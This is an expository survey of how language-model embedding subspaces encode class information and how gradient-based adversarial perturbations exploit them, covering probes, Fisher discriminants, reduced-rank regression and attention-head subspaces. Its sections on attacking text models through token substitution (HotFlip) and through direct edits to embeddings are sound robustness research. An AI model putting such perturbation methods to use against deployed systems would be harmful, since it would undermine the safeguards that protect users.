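# Low-dimensional subspaces of language model word embeddings: what they encode and how adversarial perturbations use them

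## Word embeddings, subspaces and adversarial perturbations

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, or a piece of a word, inside a language model. In current models the list has several thousand entries, so each word is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Two groups of researchers study directions in this space. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network's internal numbers represent, look for directions along which words or texts of different classes, such as nouns and verbs or praise and complaint, have different values. Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong, look for directions in which a small change most disrupts the model's output. Both groups have reported that a few directions can account for much of the effect they study. It is much less clear whether these are the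 same directions, partly because the two groups measure different things, often at different places in the model.

### From a token to a prediction

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 dimensions and, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A tokenizer cuts text into these tokens (whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and replaces each with an integer. The integer is the number of the token's row in the embedding matrix, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may be unrelated. The matrix has 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 524 million numbers, which the model learned in training. A token's row is called its static embedding because it stays the same whatever text surrounds the token.

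What happens next is a series of additions, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay it out. Each layer adds to the vector twice. An attention block adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from the same position and the positions before it, and a feed-forward block then adds a further vector that depends on the current one alone:

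x_mid = x_old + attention(x_old and the vectors before it)

x_new = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

From the first layer on, the vector is a contextual representation, and every layer produces a new one. The token "bank" has the same static embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank" but different contextual representations. (In "bank loan" the second word changes nothing at "bank", since attention in models of this kind runs only backwards.)

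After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of 4,096 numbers for every token. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its column and the final vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) names SmolLM2 and Qwen models as examples. A finding about static embeddings automatically applies to the unembedding matrix only in such models. Findings about either matrix do not carry over to the contextual representations in between, even though all of these vectors have 4,096 entries and are easy to discuss as if they shared one space.

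### Directions, subspaces and probes

The best-known evidence that directions in embedding space carry meaning is the analogy between "king" and "queen". If one fixed vector leads from masculine to feminine words, adding it to the embedding of "king" should give a point near "queen". Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed king − man + woman from a language model's static embeddings and found "queen" among the 40 nearest tokens, though not in first place, after excluding tokens that contain "king", "woman" or "women". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogy questions but less than 30% on a larger one. Some relations are close to a fixed direction and others aren't, so the results depend on which relations the test set includes.

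A subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding a few directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions. For example, the floor of a room is a two-dimensional subspace of three-dimensional space if the origin lies on it. Some features need more than one direction. Lee and colleagues cite work in which the days of the week lie on a circle inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a circle needs two dimensions.

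Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps only the part of the vector that lies in that subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the orthogonal projection is P = UUᵀ. Uᵀx gives the k coordinates of x within the subspace, and multiplying by U turns them back into a vector in the original space. For example, if the columns are the first two axes of three-dimensional space, P sends (3, 4, 5) to (3, 4, 0). The complementary matrix I − P, where I is the identity matrix, removes the part in the subspace and gives (0, 0, 5). Nearly every experiment on this subject uses one of these two operations. As a chance baseline, a randomly oriented 10-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space captures on average 10/4,096 of a vector's squared length, or about 0.24%.

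Principal components are one way to choose U. They are found by subtracting the mean from a collection of vectors, then finding the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. In a table of people's heights and arm lengths, the first component would correspond to overall body size. In *Subspace Defense*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the vectors that a text classifier computes for film reviews, and projected new vectors onto the first p components. The method doesn't use labels, so the first component may be unrelated to the difference a researcher cares about.

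A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on labelled vectors from a model without changing the model. It computes w · x + b and classifies each vector x by the sign of the result. To test for sentiment, a researcher might train a probe on the vectors of a thousand favourable and a thousand hostile reviews, then try it on new ones. If it succeeds, w is a discriminative direction. A failure may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Probes trained to distinguish "white" from "black" stones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes trained on the same model to distinguish "mine" from "yours" reached 99%.

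### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but the unembedding matrix of an 8B Llama 3 model needs a vector for each of 128,000 tokens. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) use this mismatch to illustrate superposition in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions are not quite perpendicular and overlap. Their definition also requires that it still be possible to recover approximately how active each feature is.

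The overlap has a price. Suppose a vector is a sum of feature directions v₁, v₂, … of length one, with strengths a₁, a₂, …. The dot product with vⱼ then returns

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j,

that is, the strength of feature j plus interference from every other active feature. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a cut-off at zero recovers the truth. If all three are active at strength 1 the vectors cancel and nothing is left to recover. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. Given reasonable sparsity, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* has a striking theoretical result: *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that a single layer can hold exponentially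 many features relative to its number of neurons, in a form that later layers can easily access.

Static embeddings in many trained models, though not all, have the required near-perpendicular geometry. Guha measured the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) between all pairs of token embeddings in dozens of models. In one group of models, the values cluster tightly around zero, with a tail of related pairs such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". In the other group, the average similarity is well above zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all of those models use the same matrix for input and output.

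Because of superposition, the subspace that encodes a property overlaps with other features. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) reports that moving tokens along one semantic direction, such as from "cruel" to "kind", also shifts their positions on other semantic directions, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. Removing a direction would similarly affect the features that overlap with it.

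### Small pushes that fool a model

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the model's output. Small usually means that the change δ stays within some length ε, and a person looking at the altered input would still give the original answer. To see which changes are dangerous, let L(x) be the model's loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and let g be the gradient of L at x, the vector that records how fast the loss rises with each entry of x. For small δ,

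L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ.

In this approximation, only the component of δ along the gradient g affects the loss. The most damaging perturbation of length ε points in the direction of g and raises the loss by ε times the length of g. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to g, with a cosine typically about 1/64 in magnitude, so random noise changes the loss by about 1/64 as much as a perturbation of the same length along g.

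This argument goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used images and limited the change to each entry separately. If every entry may move by at most ε, the most effective perturbation moves each one by exactly ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. For a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, this changes the output by εmn. The effect therefore grows with n, even when the change to each entry is too small to see. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, a perturbation of this kind raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

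For a linear classifier, the discriminative direction, which separates the classes, is also the attack direction, because the gradient is a multiple of the weight vector w. The two need not coincide in a deep network. Its gradient changes from one input to the next, so a researcher looking for a shared adversarial subspace has to collect many gradients and find what they have in common.

### Typed text and altered vectors

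An attacker can change each pixel value in an image by an amount too small to see, but cannot alter text this way, because each token's vector must be one of the 128,000 rows of the embedding matrix. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies optimisation over discrete tokens as a central difficulty of attacking text.

An attacker who can only type has to jump from one token to another. Replacing a token that has embedding a with one that has embedding b amounts to the perturbation δ = b − a, and the first-order formula estimates its effect as g · (b − a). A 20-token prompt allows about 2.6 million single replacements, so a way to rank them without trying each one is worth having. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes an early method, HotFlip, that uses gradients to propose replacements in this way. The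 estimate is crude, because the jump between two tokens is rarely small, and an attacker needs to run the model on the best candidates to see which of them work. (Computing the gradient takes access to the weights. Without it the attacker can borrow another model's gradient or search by trial and error.)

An attacker who has the weights can skip the tokenizer and add δ directly to the embeddings. The input is then continuous, as in image attacks, so the same formula applies and the attacker faces far fewer obstacles than when changing tokens. *MixAT* (2025) points out that the resulting vectors do not generally correspond to any token, so a user could not produce them by typing. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) mapped perturbed embeddings back to their nearest tokens and recovered the original text, even though the vectors had changed substantially. Results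 from embedding attacks therefore show which directions a model is sensitive to and describe a real threat where weights are public, but they overstate what someone can do through a chat window.

In the literature on linear structure, "adversarial" can also describe a contest between two algorithms that take turns. One, the eraser, removes directions from a set of vectors so that no probe can predict some property from what is left. The other trains the best probe it can. This produces a subspace that carries information about the property, so the subspace is discriminative despite the procedure's name. The procedure doesn't alter any inputs or cause a language model to make mistakes.

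### What "a few directions" can mean

Much of the work on discriminative directions is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that this is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one. Lee and colleagues object that its usual form, that *some* features are directions, is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that the hypothesis was not meant to cover the feature given as a counterexample.

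The claim that information concentrates in a few directions has the same looseness. It covers at least four claims that an experiment could refute separately. With P as the projection onto the few directions in question:

1. The directions are sufficient. A probe trained on Px classifies about as well as a probe trained on the full vectors x.
2. The directions are necessary. A new probe trained on the remainder, (I − P)x, does worse than one trained on x.
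3. The directions are those of largest variance, that is, the first principal components.
4. The directions are the ones attacks use. Perturbations that fool the model lie largely within the subspace.

Sufficiency, necessity and high variance need not occur together. If two coordinates each hold a perfect copy of the class label, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the copies are noisy and the noise is independent, a probe does best with both coordinates, so each is necessary in the sense above but neither is sufficient. If one coordinate records word frequency with a very large spread and another records the word's class with a very small one, the first principal component follows word frequency, and a researcher who keeps only that component loses the class information.

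The fourth claim concerns what the model computes, whereas the other three concern only the vectors. A probe may be able to read the class perfectly from a coordinate, but if the later layers ignore that coordinate, its gradient is zero and an attacker gains nothing by changing it. Conversely, a coordinate that barely varies on ordinary text may have a large weight in later layers, so that an attacker can change the output substantially by perturbing it even though a probe finds nothing there. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a model has formed a representation, which probes can establish, and whether the model uses it, which can only be tested by intervening on the model.

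Published results tend to support one or two of the four claims. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, report that in 11 models, texts on six scientific topics are linearly separable in low-dimensional subspaces, which is evidence for sufficiency. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) places toxic content in 0.12–0.47% of the hidden space, or 5 to 19 directions out of 4,096, and proposes removing them. A drop in toxic output after the removal would show that the model had used those directions. Testing necessity, the second claim, would require training a new probe on what remains. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the positions of words on many antonym scales reduce to about three dimensions. This shows how the scales overlap, but the embeddings could still vary in thousands of other ways.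 *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confined perturbations to a subspace and studied how their success depends on its dimension, which doesn't by itself show whether the subspace contains information about the classes.

These studies also look at different vectors. Kozlowski and colleagues used static embeddings, Saglam and colleagues used hidden states from inside the network, and Zheng and colleagues used the top layer of a classifier. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every such claim. This is reasonable because a three-dimensional result about the embedding matrix of one model neither confirms nor contradicts a ten-dimensional result about the twentieth layer of another.

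## How directions that separate classes are found

To find a direction that separates classes, a researcher usually starts with a few hundred or a few thousand vectors from one layer of a model, each labeled with its class. Methods for computing the direction differ mainly in how they treat variation unrelated to the classes.

Suppose there are two classes of equal size. Along the x axis, the vectors have a variance of 100 and both classes have the same mean, so x carries no information about the class. Along the y axis, the variance within each class is 1 and the class means are +2 and −2. The gap between the means adds 4 to the variance of y, for a total of 5. The first principal component is therefore the x axis, which has 100/105, or about 95%, of the variance, but a classifier that uses only x is right half the time. A classifier that uses only y, which has about 5% of the variance,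 is right 97.7% of the time with a cut-off at zero. It misclassifies only vectors that lie more than two standard deviations from their class mean toward the other class.

### Difference of class means

The simplest method is to average the vectors in each class and subtract:

d = μ₁ − μ₂,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means. A new vector h gets the score d · h, and a higher score means that h looks more like class 1. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes the usual recipe for a language model, which is to run it on prompts from two conditions, record the contextual representation at the last token of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other. There is nothing to train and no setting to tune. In the two-axis example the exact class means give d = (0, 4), which is the y axis.

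In practice the exact means are unknown. With 50 examples per class, the estimated difference along x has a standard error of √(100/50 + 100/50) = 2, so a typical estimate is (2, 4) instead of (0, 4). That direction is only 27 degrees off, but accuracy drops from 97.7% to about 65% because even a modest weight on x adds a lot of irrelevant spread. With 5,000 examples per class, the typical error along x falls to 0.2 and accuracy rises to 96%.

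One way to catch this problem is to compute the direction separately on two halves of the data and check whether the results agree. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) did this with twenty splits, for mean differences and for the weights of logistic regression probes (linear probes that output a probability). In one model, with English text and vectors from the last token, the agreement was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights, where 1 would mean identical directions. For Yoruba, the figures were about 0.1 and about zero respectively, so two halves of the same dataset gave nearly unrelated directions. The lower agreement for probes makes sense when there are more dimensions than examples, because many hyperplanes then separate the training data perfectly, and small changes in the sample determine which one training finds.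 Such a probe may still classify well, but its weight vector is poor evidence of where the model represents the concept.

### Principal components of contrast pairs

Contrast pairs can also cancel irrelevant variation. Each pair consists of two texts that differ in one respect, such as "the film was wonderful" and "the film was dreadful". *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes three steps: subtracting one text's vector from the other's within each pair, subtracting the average difference from all the differences, and taking the first principal component of the result.

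The middle step, subtracting the average difference, can remove what the pairs have in common. If every pair differed by the same vector, only zeros would remain. In general, subtracting the average leaves only the variation among the differences, which may have little to do with what they share. A researcher can avoid this by randomly choosing the order of subtraction for each pair, positive minus negative or negative minus positive, so that the average is already near zero.

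Even then, the members of each pair have to match closely in x. In the two-axis example with random ordering, the differences along y have a variance of 18, with 16 from the gap of 4 between the class means and 2 from the spread within the classes. If the members of a pair are unrelated in x, their differences along x have a variance of 200, and the first component is again the x axis, which doesn't separate the classes. The first component is the y axis only if the x values within pairs have a correlation above 0.91.

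The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researcher still needs the labels to decide which end corresponds to "wonderful". The mean difference has a fixed orientation, and *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* cites earlier work in which the mean difference often recovered directions better than principal components did.

### Fisher's linear discriminant

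Ronald Fisher's method from 1936 takes account of irrelevant spread explicitly. It picks the direction w that maximises the squared distance between the projected class means relative to the variance within the classes:

(w · μ₁ − w · μ₂)² / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies within a class and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Setting the gradient of this ratio to zero shows that Σw must be proportional to μ₁ − μ₂, so, up to scale,

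w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).

In the two-axis example, Σ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the x entry by 100 and leaves the y entry unchanged. The noisy mean difference (2, 4) becomes (0.02, 4), and accuracy rises from 65% back to 97.7%.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that Fisher's direction is the same as the mean difference when both classes have equal and spherical covariance, meaning the same variance in every direction. The two also agree whenever the mean difference lies along a principal axis of Σ, which is why the exact means already gave the right answer above. Otherwise they can point in quite different directions, and this matters most when features overlap.

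Suppose the truth of a statement moves a model's vector along (1, 0), while its topic, independently of truth, moves the vector much further along (0.6, 0.8). The mean difference between true and false statements is then (1, 0). Fisher's direction is close to (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the topic direction, so the topic cancels out of the score. Its cosine with the mean difference is 0.8. Fisher's direction is better for telling true statements from false ones, but (1, 0) is the natural candidate for an experiment that adds or subtracts truth, because the model's vectors move along it when truth changes.

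*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) notes that logistic regression can also miss the direction of truth when another feature overlaps with it. It proposes using the plain difference between class means instead, and applies the covariance correction only when the covariance of the data to be classified is known. Its mean-difference probes were about as accurate as logistic regression and found directions that influenced the model's outputs more.

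The correction needs a lot of data. For vectors of 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions. The standard fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal. It is also common to compute the discriminant within the leading principal components, though keeping only one of them would discard y in the two-axis example.

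### At most C − 1 directions

The method extends to C classes. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the general criterion, in which the numerator becomes wᵀS_B w. S_B is the between-class scatter matrix,

S_B = Σ_c n_c (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the classes, n_c is the size of class c, μ_c is its mean and μ is the overall mean. The overall mean is the weighted average of the class means, so the C vectors μ_c − μ, weighted by class size, add up to zero. At most C − 1 of them can be independent. S_B therefore has rank at most C − 1, and Fisher's method can return at most C − 1 useful directions. Three class means always lie in a plane, for instance, however many dimensions surround it.

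For two classes the bound is one. A two-class linear classifier always uses a single direction, because w · h + b turns a vector into one number however the model has encoded the information. Finding one direction for one concept is therefore no evidence that the model compressed anything, although results are often reported as if it were. For example, if a model spread the difference between praise and complaint evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, with equal and independent noise in each, the discriminant would still be a single direction, the vector with 1/64 in every entry.

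*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) contrasts prompts that call for reasoning with prompts that call for factual recall. It compares classification from one direction, the difference between the class means, with a full probe on 1,024 dimensions, and concludes that a single direction describes the separation well if the two perform equally well. But the full probe also scores examples along one direction, its weight vector, so projecting onto that vector ranks them exactly as the probe does. The comparison is still useful for testing whether the mean difference does as well as the best direction a probe can find.

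*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) places the signal for whether a model's answer is correct in two to eight dimensions. It also notes that a hyperplane between two class means separates correct from incorrect answers. A hyperplane has only one perpendicular direction, so two to eight can't be the number of directions that a linear classifier needs. The paper bases its claim about how many dimensions the model's mechanism occupies on distributed alignment search, an intervention method that varies the number of dimensions directly.

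A more substantial claim is that *many* features share few dimensions. To test it, a researcher could find directions for 200 concepts, stack them into a matrix and measure how many dimensions they span. If all 200 lay close to a ten-dimensional subspace, that would be real compression. Kozlowski and colleagues found evidence of this kind, with many antonym scales reducing to about three dimensions.

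*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) looked for dimensions that concepts share when three language models do arithmetic. Probes could read the concept in 89% of the 1,620 cases tested, using subspaces with a median of nine dimensions. Nine is also the maximum for a concept with ten values, such as a digit, so the median alone shows little. Subspaces aligned more closely than chance for about 80% of concept pairs in addition and 90% in multiplication. The paper acknowledges that this is partly because related concepts are functions of the same digits. Correlated labels produce similar directions even if the model does not share dimensions to save space, so a test for sharing needs concepts whose labels are unrelated in the data.

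### Rank-constrained probes

For problems with many classes, the number of dimensions needed to separate them has to be measured. The standard English scheme has 45 part-of-speech tags, which gives an upper bound of 44 dimensions, but fewer could be enough. If the 45 class means lay on a circle, for example, a linear classifier could distinguish all of them in two dimensions.

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, set out to find the smallest sufficient subspace for problems like this. They used two language models from 2018, ELMo and BERT, and looked for the smallest d that satisfies

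accuracy from all D dimensions − accuracy from d dimensions ≤ α,

with α = 0.05. Their procedure runs as follows.

1. Train a probe on the full vectors and record its accuracy on words it has not seen.
2. Choose a value of d and place a d × D matrix Π in front of a new probe, so that the probe receives only the d numbers in Πh.
3. Train Π and the probe together by gradient descent.
4. Repeat for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32, then for 64, 128 and further doublings, and report the smallest d whose accuracy is within α of the best.

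The sweep over ranks is necessary because rank only takes whole-number values, so gradient descent can't lower it gradually. Hernandez and Andreas gave the probe a single word's vector to predict its part of speech, and two words' vectors joined end to end to predict the grammatical relation between them. For part-of-speech tags, ten or fewer dimensions were enough at every layer they tested.

Their probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer, so it can draw curved boundaries inside the subspace. The result therefore doesn't show that the classes are linearly separable there, even though Π is linear, and a linear probe generally did somewhat worse. A flexible probe could also succeed by memorising which tag goes with which word. To check for this, they used control tasks that assign the same set of labels arbitrarily. If arbitrary labels also fit into a few dimensions, the low number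 reflects the probe's flexibility rather than anything about language. Most controls needed many more dimensions than the real tasks. The exception was a control with only three labels, which Hernandez and Andreas suspect was too easy.

Many of the 45 tags are rare, so a subspace can misclassify every instance of several of them and still be within the tolerance of five percentage points from the best overall accuracy. The reported d is therefore best read as the number of dimensions that suffice for the common tags. It also depends on gradient descent finding a good Π. If training misses a smaller subspace that meets the tolerance, the reported d is too large.

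The rows of Π need not be perpendicular or have length one, so Π is not strictly a projection. To remove the subspace spanned by these rows from the model's vectors, Hernandez and Andreas computed perpendicular unit vectors that span it, collected them as the columns of U, and applied I − UUᵀ.

### Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression imposes the same kind of bottleneck. Unlike a probe, which predicts a class, it can predict any set of numbers, and its solution has an exact formula. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) explains the method for neuroscientists, who use it to find the few dimensions through which one brain area influences another.

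Put the model's vectors into the rows of a matrix H, and the numbers to predict into the rows of a matrix Z. Ordinary regression finds the weight matrix W that makes HW as close as possible to Z. Reduced-rank regression adds the condition that W = ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns each, and minimises

‖Z − HABᵀ‖²,

the sum of the squared errors. The columns of A are the r directions in the model's space that the prediction depends on. The solution takes three steps.

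1. Solve the ordinary regression, which gives Ŵ = (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀZ.
2. Compute the predictions HŴ and find their first r principal components. These are the columns of B.
3. Set A = ŴB.

This method also uses principal components, but it takes them from the predictions, HŴ. A direction that predicts nothing has no effect on HŴ, however large its variance, so the method ignores it. In the two-axis example with the class as the target, Ŵ gives x a weight of zero and the method returns y.

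The second step is needed because, as Wu and Pillow show, the best rank-r approximation of Ŵ can discard directions that explain more variance than the ones it keeps. Suppose one input direction has a weight of 2 and a variance of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a variance of 9. The variance each explains is its own variance times its squared weight, so the first explains 4 and the second explains 9. A rank-1 approximation of Ŵ keeps the first direction because its weight is larger, whereas reduced-rank regression keeps the second because it explains more variance.

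If Z contains class labels, with one column per class and a 1 in the column for each vector's class, the C − 1 bound applies again. The columns always add up to 1, so at most C − 1 of them are independent after subtracting the means. With other targets the rank can be much higher, so a low rank is more informative. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, predicted the brain activity of people listening to speech from the contextual representations of several language models. In one dataset with 1,330 electrodes, about 20 dimensions on average were enough to reach 99% of the best prediction. Tens of dimensions were still enough when they learned the subspace from all participants but one and fitted only the final mapping to the person left out.

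The low dimensionality may come from the brain data rather than the language models. Reduced-rank regression finds the dimensions that the inputs and targets share, and nearby electrodes may record much the same signal. If the predictable part of the brain data had only 20 dimensions, the method would return about 20, no matter how many dimensions the model used for language.

The estimated rank also depends on how many examples there are and how noisy they are. When examples are few or noisy, Wu and Pillow recommend a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights and changes only the first step of the calculation. In recordings from two areas of a primate's visual cortex, with 111 neurons in one and 37 in the other, plain reduced-rank regression predicted best at rank 4. With the penalty, prediction kept improving up to rank 7. Without it, noise would have led a researcher to report a subspace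 three dimensions too small.

### Subspaces from the model's own weights

All of these methods need labels or other targets. Researchers can avoid this need by using the model's weights, which determine the directions each part of the network can read and write.

Directions are easiest to find in the unembedding matrix, where each token's vector is the direction that raises that token's score. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* builds directions from tokens to promote, such as those that begin a refusal, and tokens to contrast them with. The contrast is needed because raising every token's score by the same amount leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The method's weakness is that a person chooses the tokens by hand.

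Attention heads can be used to find larger subspaces. An attention block has several parallel heads, each of which moves information between positions in its own way. In Llama-2-7b, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, a head multiplies a vector by a value matrix V, which reduces it to 128 numbers, and then by an output matrix O, which turns those back into 4,096. The product OV has rank at most 128, so each head can only pass on information from a small subspace. If a head's function is known, this subspace can be used to locate the information for that function.

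*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified heads that copy word meanings and heads that copy literal tokens. The test for meaning uses words that the tokenizer splits, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt is a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again. In a second prompt, the researchers replaced the first half with other tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the position just before the "w" is due, inserted it into the run on the second prompt, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose one step later. A head that raises the probability of a token two places ahead is probably carrying the whole word. They averaged this score over 1,024 names and phrases. For literal copying, they used random tokens and looked only one place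 ahead. The highest-scoring heads on the two tests were mostly different.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, then added up the OV matrices of the 80 best concept heads:

L = Σ O_h V_h, summed over the chosen heads h.

Feucht and colleagues multiplied the model's contextual representations by L and repeated the old analogy test, which checks, for example, whether Athens − Greece + China lands nearest to Beijing among all the words in the task. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The same construction with token heads helped with spelling changes such as code − coding = dance − dancing. On the project's web page, they put that improvement at roughly 30% to 80%. The raw vectors evidently contain the relations, but other information about the words interferes with the arithmetic.

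L isn't strictly a projection onto a subspace, because measurement showed that its 80 heads, each of rank 128, together cover all 4,096 dimensions. But accuracy held up when the researchers kept only the 256 largest components of L, so about 6% of the dimensions were enough for these tasks. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, the selected heads did no better than the sum of all the model's heads. The method can't handle opposites, since "possible" − "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" − "possible". Nobody has to label words by class, but the method still depends on human judgement, because somebody designed the copying test used to choose the heads.

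### Neighbour distance minimisation

Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, try to avoid any such judgement. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, divides the whole space into perpendicular subspaces using only the vectors the model produces for ordinary text.

The idea builds on superposition, in which features that never occur together can share dimensions with little interference. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "under", so a model can pack all the possible previous tokens into one subspace. Features that often occur together, such as the previous token and the topic, interfere less if they are in perpendicular subspaces. Suppose two variables each have ten possible values. In a subspace that holds only one variable, the vectors form ten clusters and every vector has close neighbours.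 In a subspace that mixes both, the vectors can form a hundred clusters, and neighbours are further apart. Short distances to the nearest neighbour therefore suggest that the space has been divided correctly.

The procedure searches for a rotation R of the space that makes these distances short.

1. Start with R as the identity matrix and cut the coordinates into equal blocks. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, Huang and Hahn used blocks of 32.
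2. Multiply a batch of vectors by R and find each vector's nearest neighbour separately within each block.
3. Adjust R by gradient descent to shorten those distances, keeping it orthogonal.
4. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between every pair of blocks, which is how much one block's content tells you about the other's. Merge the pairs for which this exceeds a threshold, after dividing by their combined dimension. Stop when there are none left to merge.

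Keeping R orthogonal prevents gradient descent from shortening every distance by shrinking the space. An orthogonal matrix leaves distances in the full space unchanged, so R can improve the objective only by changing how the variation is divided among the blocks.

Huang and Hahn first tried this on a small artificial network that stored 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features were split into two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. The method recovered two six-dimensional subspaces, each of which depended almost entirely on one group. In networks with more features, it sometimes got stuck and left a few subspaces that mixed groups.

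The correct subspaces for GPT-2 Small aren't known, so they used five pieces of information whose location and role earlier research had worked out, such as which token came before. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with contents from a different input and measured how concentrated the effect on the output was, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces matter equally and close to 1 when one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation, 0.38 for the better of two divisions by principal components, and 0.56 for a method that clusters features from a sparse autoencoder (a separate network trained to break vectors into many rarely active features). The 0.71 is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of 24 combinations of settings, as judged by this same test. But the others scored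 at least 0.52, and 22 of the 24 beat the sparse-autoencoder method, so the advantage doesn't depend on a single combination of settings.

Many of the subspaces were also interpretable. Huang and Hahn took one occurrence of the token "a" in GPT-2 Small and looked for other inputs with similar contents in a given subspace. The matches in one subspace were other instances of "a". In another they were tokens that followed "under", in a third tokens at around position 118, and in a fourth texts about licences and permission.

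The method returns unlabelled subspaces, so someone looking for a discriminative direction still has to find out what each one encodes. With a starting size of 32 dimensions, it can't isolate a variable that needs only one or two, as sentiment might, and Huang and Hahn found no clear meaning for some of the smaller subspaces. It also assumes that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular. The number of subspaces depends partly on the settings the researcher chooses. Raising the merging threshold from 0.02 to 0.05, with the other settings at their best values, increased the count from 9 in each of the four layers to between 12 and 15.

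## How directions that fool a model are found

Vectors and labels are enough to find directions that separate classes. Finding directions that fool a model also requires the model's gradients, because a perturbation works only if the output responds to it. A deep network's gradient changes from one input to the next, so researchers look for directions that many gradients share.

### Eigenvectors of the gradient matrix

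*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) describes the main method for a classifier with two classes. The classifier computes a number f(x) and picks the positive class if f(x) is above zero, so an attacker starting from a positive input tries to lower f(x) to zero or below.

1. Take n inputs that the model assigns to the positive class and compute the gradient of f at each.
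2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction remains, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix J. With 1,000 inputs of 4,096 dimensions, J is 1,000 × 4,096.
3. Form the matrix JᵀJ/n, which is 4,096 × 4,096.
4. Take the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They span the candidate adversarial subspace.

For any unit vector v, vᵀ(JᵀJ/n)v is the average squared cosine between v and the gradients. The first eigenvector of JᵀJ/n maximizes this average, the second maximizes it among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Every row of J has length 1, so the eigenvalues add to 1, and the sum of the first k is the average share of a gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the first k eigenvectors.

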